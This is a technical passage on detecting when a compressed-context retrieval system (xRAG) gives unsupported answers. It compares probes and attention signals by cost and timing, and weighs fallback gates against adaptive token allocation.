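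Because the fault here is in the source, measuring attention more accurately wouldn't help, but comparing several sources or showing a person the passage can. To find the passage to show, Bouke's method removes one chunk of the context at a time and picks the chunk whose removal makes the sentence least probable. Three annotators checked 120 supported sentences and judged that the chunk fully or partly supported the sentence in 82.5% of cases. A reader who sees "1932" next to the passage it came from can ask whether the passage is right. People can't read a compressed token in the same way, so an operator of a system like xRAG would have to keep the original text and show that instead.

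## What the forward pass costs and what can be known without it

An operator who keeps the original text can also use it to repair answers, by having the generator read the full passage instead of the compressed token when a detector flags a question. Belikova and colleagues propose a gate of this kind, and they prefer the probe to attention partly because attention requires a forward pass through the generator. But the generator has to make that pass anyway to answer from the compressed token, so it is extra computation only if the operator discards the answer. Extracting the attention weights adds separate overhead, which can be the larger problem for long inputs.

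### When each signal becomes available

| Signal | Earliest point | What has to run first | What a warning can still save |
|---|---|---|---|
| document length, perplexity and compressibility | when the document enters the collection | for perplexity, the language model reads the full text | compressing an unsuitable document |
| probe on question and document vectors | when the retriever returns a passage | the embedding model, which the search needs anyway | the generator's whole run |
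| attention from question positions | when the generator has read its input | one pass over the compressed token and the question | writing the answer |
| attention from answer positions | while the generator writes | the answer so far | the rest of the answer |

Of the document statistics, length and compressibility take almost no computing. Perplexity takes more than its place in the table suggests, because the language model has to process the full text, which compression was meant to avoid. Perplexity doesn't depend on the question, so an operator only has to compute it once per document, but for xRAG's 37 million passages that still means processing about 6.7 billion tokens.

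The probe needs little beyond what retrieval already provides. The document's vector is in the search index, and the retriever has already computed the question's vector to search it. The main addition is running xRAG's projector on the question, which takes about 33 million multiplications, compared with roughly 7 billion for each token that Mistral-7B processes. Storing the vectors for all 37 million passages takes about 300 GB at 16 bits per number. By comparison, *xRAG* cites 1.05 MB per token for methods that store the generator's internal activations, and at that rate even one token per passage would take 39 TB.

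Belikova and colleagues' question-position attention weights exist before the generator writes its first word, and the middle-layer ones exist halfway through the pass, although the paper classes attention as a signal from after the generator runs. Luo and colleagues' system uses attention computed after 13 layers to drop irrelevant documents before the generator answers. This shortened the input 17-fold and cut the total waiting time, including the partial pass, to 49% of what the uncompressed documents took.

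Attention from answer positions is the last signal to become available, but a detector can still use it to stop a bad answer partway through. Bar-Shalom and colleagues halted each answer when their detector's score passed a cut-off and kept only the text before that point. A stricter cut-off leaves less text and fewer unsupported words. On a measure that averages the error rate over all cut-offs, their detector scored 8.9 and word probabilities scored 12.3 (lower is better). xRAG's answers are often only a few words long, so halting them early would save little.

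### The cost of running the generator

In *xRAG*, Cheng and colleagues measured how much computation the compressed token saves. They ran Mistral-7B on an A100 GPU and recorded GPU time per batch of questions and arithmetic operations per generated token.

| Dataset | GPU time, full text (ms) | GPU time, xRAG (ms) | Time saving | Operations saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactKG | 431.5 | 215.6 | 2.01× | 3.63× |
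| Natural Questions | 918.7 | 611.3 | 1.51× | 3.48× |
| TriviaQA | 807.1 | 512.1 | 1.57× | 3.38× |
| WebQuestions | 872.6 | 577.3 | 1.51× | 3.63× |
| Average | | | 1.64× | 3.53× |

xRAG reduces time less than it reduces operations, probably because both systems have to write the answer one token at a time. At each step the GPU spends most of its time loading the model's parameters from memory, and a shorter input doesn't change that. The results on FactKG fit this explanation. The task there is only to judge whether a claim is true, so the answers are short, and xRAG halves the time.

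These figures include writing the answer. Measuring attention from question positions requires only reading the prompt, which takes even less compute. If the instructions and question take up 25 tokens, the generator reads 26 tokens with xRAG and 200 with a 175-token passage. If an operator flags a question after the xRAG prompt is read and switches to the full text, the 26 tokens already read add about an eighth to the reading that the full text needs.

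### Getting the weights out

A generator computes its attention weights but usually doesn't keep them. Storing them all takes $2LHT^2$ bytes at 16 bits per weight, for $L$ layers, $H$ heads and $T$ tokens. With 32 layers of 32 heads, that is about 20 MB for 100 tokens and 33 GB for 4,000. Software that reads and discards one layer at a time needs only about 1 GB for 4,000 tokens, but moving that much data in and out of GPU memory is slow.

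FlashAttention, a method that popular serving systems such as vLLM use by default, avoids storing the weights at all. It works through the keys in blocks. For each query it keeps the largest score so far, $m$, and a running sum $\ell$. When a block raises the largest score to $m'$, it updates the sum:

$$\ell \leftarrow e^{m-m'}\,\ell + \sum_{j \in \text{block}} e^{s_j - m'}$$

It updates the weighted sum of the value vectors in the same way and divides by $\ell$ at the end. By then it has discarded the block's scores, so a detector has no matrix of weights to read.

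The information needed to rebuild any single weight survives, however. FlashAttention stores the logarithm of the softmax denominator for each query, $\text{LSE}_i = m + \log \ell$, and a weight is

$$a_{ij} = \exp(s_{ij} - \text{LSE}_i)$$

For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the log-sum-exp (LSE) is 2.41, and the middle token's weight is $e^{1-2.41} \approx 0.24$, which matches the ordinary softmax.

For a twelve-token question and one compressed token, a detector for xRAG needs only 12,288 attention weights across all 1,024 heads, or about 25 KB. Recomputing each weight takes a dot product of two 128-number vectors, so the total is about 1.6 million multiplications, which is negligible compared with the forward pass. The software has to do this as each layer runs, because serving systems store the keys and values but not the queries.

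*FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) sorts attention statistics by how much extra computation they need. Attention mass is among those that need the least. The program keeps a second running sum over only the tokens of interest, rescales it along with the running softmax denominator $\ell$, and divides it by $\ell$ at the end. Entropy needs one more running sum of the same kind. All three kinds of feature in the overflow study therefore need almost no extra computation. Statistics about how much attention each token receives from all later positions require a second pass over the scores, because each query's denominator is final only after its last block.

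On Qwen3-8B, computing the statistics used by five published detectors in every head of every layer increased forward-pass time by 16% at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% at 35,000. With a 7,200-token input that included a 785-token answer, storing the attention weights added 501 ms and 2.1 GB of memory, while the new method added 53 ms and 23 MB. On short inputs, the method still adds a fixed 47–60 ms per pass, mostly from its Python code. An xRAG input is short enough that an operator could reasonably run ordinary attention and store all 20 MB of weights instead.

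Exporting attention is harder in live serving, where the model handles many requests at once. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *OrigaMI*, modified FlashAttention inside vLLM to export attention weights above a chosen threshold. On Llama-3.1-8B with 16,000-token inputs, this lowered throughput by 5.2%, compared with 19.9% for recomputing the scores separately. The threshold keeps the output small, since at most 20 weights in each row of the attention matrix can reach 0.05. But it would work badly for a compressed token, because a detector may need to measure low attention. A threshold of 0.05 would omit weights of both 0.04 and 0.001, so the detector couldn't distinguish them. Blum and colleagues say that they could export the weights at chosen positions instead without restructuring their program.

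Reading attention while the model writes also adds little time. Bar-Shalom and colleagues' detector increased the time per token on Llama-2-13B by 6–8%, depending on the detector's version, although they timed only one example. In the faster version, the detector's own network took 0.3 ms of the added 2.6 ms. Most of the rest went to extracting the attention, which meant running the model with a slower standard program, and to updating the detector's graph of tokens.

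### Models with little or no attention to read

Companies that offer a model only through an online service generally don't expose its attention weights, so systems that send retrieved text to a hosted model usually can't measure attention to it. This hardly affects xRAG, whose operator already needs access to the model to put a vector directly into the generator's input.

A second, open model (the reader) can process the context and the finished answer instead, which requires one more forward pass. Volodichev and colleagues tested this with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets of supported and unsupported answers. They used an F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. Adding attention features to the reader's hidden vectors or output probabilities raised the score significantly in six of twelve pairings of dataset and reader, and never lowered it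 significantly. With the 8-billion-parameter reader on one dataset, the score rose from 0.742 with hidden vectors alone to 0.791 with attention added. The overflow study did not test such a combination. These results are some evidence that attention could improve a probe there too, but they concern a reader's attention to text, and the most successful features measured which tokens drew the most attention from the answer in every head.

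Hybrid architectures have fewer attention layers for a detector to read. In RecurrentGemma-2B, 8 of 26 layers use attention, with 80 heads in all, and the rest pass information through a recurrent state. Jamba-Mini has attention in 4 of 32 layers. *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* describes similar mixtures in other recent models, in which most layers attend only to nearby text or keep a fixed-size summary of the past. A detector could miss any influence a document has through those layers.

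Even so, the remaining attention layers may be unusually informative. When Michalak and Abreu switched off all the attention heads in three hybrid models, accuracy at retrieving a planted fact fell to zero, even when the prompt repeated the text and the question. Exact retrieval in these models depended entirely on a few layers, so anyone building a detector would at least know which layers to examine. No one seems to have tested whether retrieval from a compressed token also depends on them.

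### A gate that falls back to the full text

How useful a gate is depends on the detector, the share of answers that overflow and the price of the full text. Take 1,000 questions, of which 200 overflow, and assume that each detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width for the two groups. These are illustrative assumptions, since the overflow study doesn't report how common overflow was. If $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point, a detector with false-alarm rate $f$ catches this share of the overflow cases:

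$$\Phi\big(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}) + \Phi^{-1}(f)\big)$$

With the study's average scores of 0.62 for attention and 0.72 for the probe, the formula gives:

| False-alarm rate | Needless fallbacks | Overflow caught with attention | Overflow caught with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 23 | 41 |
| 20% | 160 | 68 | 99 |
| 50% | 400 | 133 | 159 |

At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the probe flags 259 questions, and answering them with the full text corrects 99 answers. Attention flags 228 questions, which leads to 68 corrections. Choosing 200 questions at random would lead to 40. If attention's errors were independent of the probe's, using both would correct about 107 answers.

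Raising the probe's false-alarm rate from 20% to 50% brings diminishing returns. It sends 300 more questions to the full text and repairs 60 more answers, or one in five, compared with nearly two in five among the first 259 questions sent. Choosing the extra 300 at random from the questions not yet flagged would repair about 41.

The timing of the warning matters as well as its accuracy. The next table shows how much extra computing each repaired answer takes at the 20% rate, compared with always using the compressed token. One unit is the computing needed for one answer from the compressed token. The table uses three values for an answer from the full text. The first two are xRAG's average ratios for GPU time and operations, and the third represents a much longer document.

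| Cost of a full-text answer | Probe, before the generator runs | Attention, before the first word | Attention, after the whole answer | Full text for every question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| 3.53 | 6.6 | 8.5 | 11.8 | 12.7 |
| 10 | 23.6 | 30.1 | 33.5 | 45.0 |

The column for attention before the first word leaves out the compute for reading the short input, so the true figure is a little higher. When the full text takes only 1.64 times as much compute as the short input, checking attention only after the whole answer is worse than abandoning compression, which repairs all 200 answers with less compute per repair. When the full text takes ten times as much, the wasted run matters little, and most of the probe's advantage comes from its better accuracy.

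The calculation leaves out questions that the model answers correctly from the compressed token but wrongly from the full text, where a fallback loses a correct answer. On TriviaQA these are about as common as overflow. Suppose they make up 200 of the other 800 questions, and the gate flags them at the same 20% rate. The fallback then loses 40 correct answers, so the net gain is 28 with attention and 59 with the probe. Using the full text for every question would gain 200 and lose 200. A gate could therefore be more accurate than either the compressed token or the full text alone, even when those two are equally accurate overall. But a detector might flag these questions more often than 20% of the time, since many are probably borderline, and Belikova and colleagues left them out of both training and testing.

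### Preventing overflow instead

Another way to use the computing is to compress less where it matters. *AdaMem*, from September 2026, describes a system that gives relevant passages more compressed tokens under a fixed total. A small compressor reads each of 25 retrieved passages together with the question, and produces a set of possible compressed tokens and a relevance score. The scores then determine each passage's share of the budget $B$:

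$$a_i = B \cdot \frac{e^{\hat{s}_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\hat{s}_k/\tau}}$$

Here $\hat{s}_i$ is the passage's score, standardised within the set of retrieved passages, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the system favours the highest-scoring passages. Suppose three passages with scores of 1.22, 0 and −1.22 share 12 tokens. An even split gives each passage 4. After rounding, $\tau = 1$ gives them 9, 2 and 1, and $\tau = 0.5$ gives them 11, 1 and 0.

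The researchers compared this with OSCAR, a similar compressor that gives every passage the same rate of compression. At 16 to 1, adaptive allocation improved the share of answers containing an accepted answer by an average of 3.4% in relative terms. At 64 to 1 the improvement was 14.6%, as one would expect if a tight budget makes an even split more wasteful. For two of the six datasets, the scores at 64 to 1 were:

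| Method | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Time per TriviaQA question (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| even allocation | 77.1 | 36.3 | 143 |
| adaptive allocation | 83.3 | 44.2 | 153 |
| full text | 84.4 | 51.5 | 667 |

Adaptive allocation recovers 85% of the gap to the full text on TriviaQA and 52% on HotpotQA, and adds only 10 ms per question on TriviaQA. No one has tested whether a probe would work as well on OSCAR as on xRAG. If it did, a gate with a 20% false-alarm rate would catch about half the overflow cases but raise the average time to about 280 ms. Where both are possible, preventing overflow through adaptive allocation looks like a better use of computing than detecting it with a gate.

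Reallocating tokens isn't always possible, though. xRAG gives a single passage a single token, so there is nothing to reallocate. AdaMem's compressor also has to reread the passages for every question, whereas xRAG looks up vectors it computed in advance. A mistaken relevance score can leave a useful passage with no tokens, and extra tokens may not help if the generator fails to use the ones it has.

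The remaining seven-point gap on HotpotQA leaves many errors for a detector to find. But attention mass would be harder to interpret in such a system, because it tends to rise with the number of tokens a passage gets. A detector would have to correct for token count before treating low attention as a warning.
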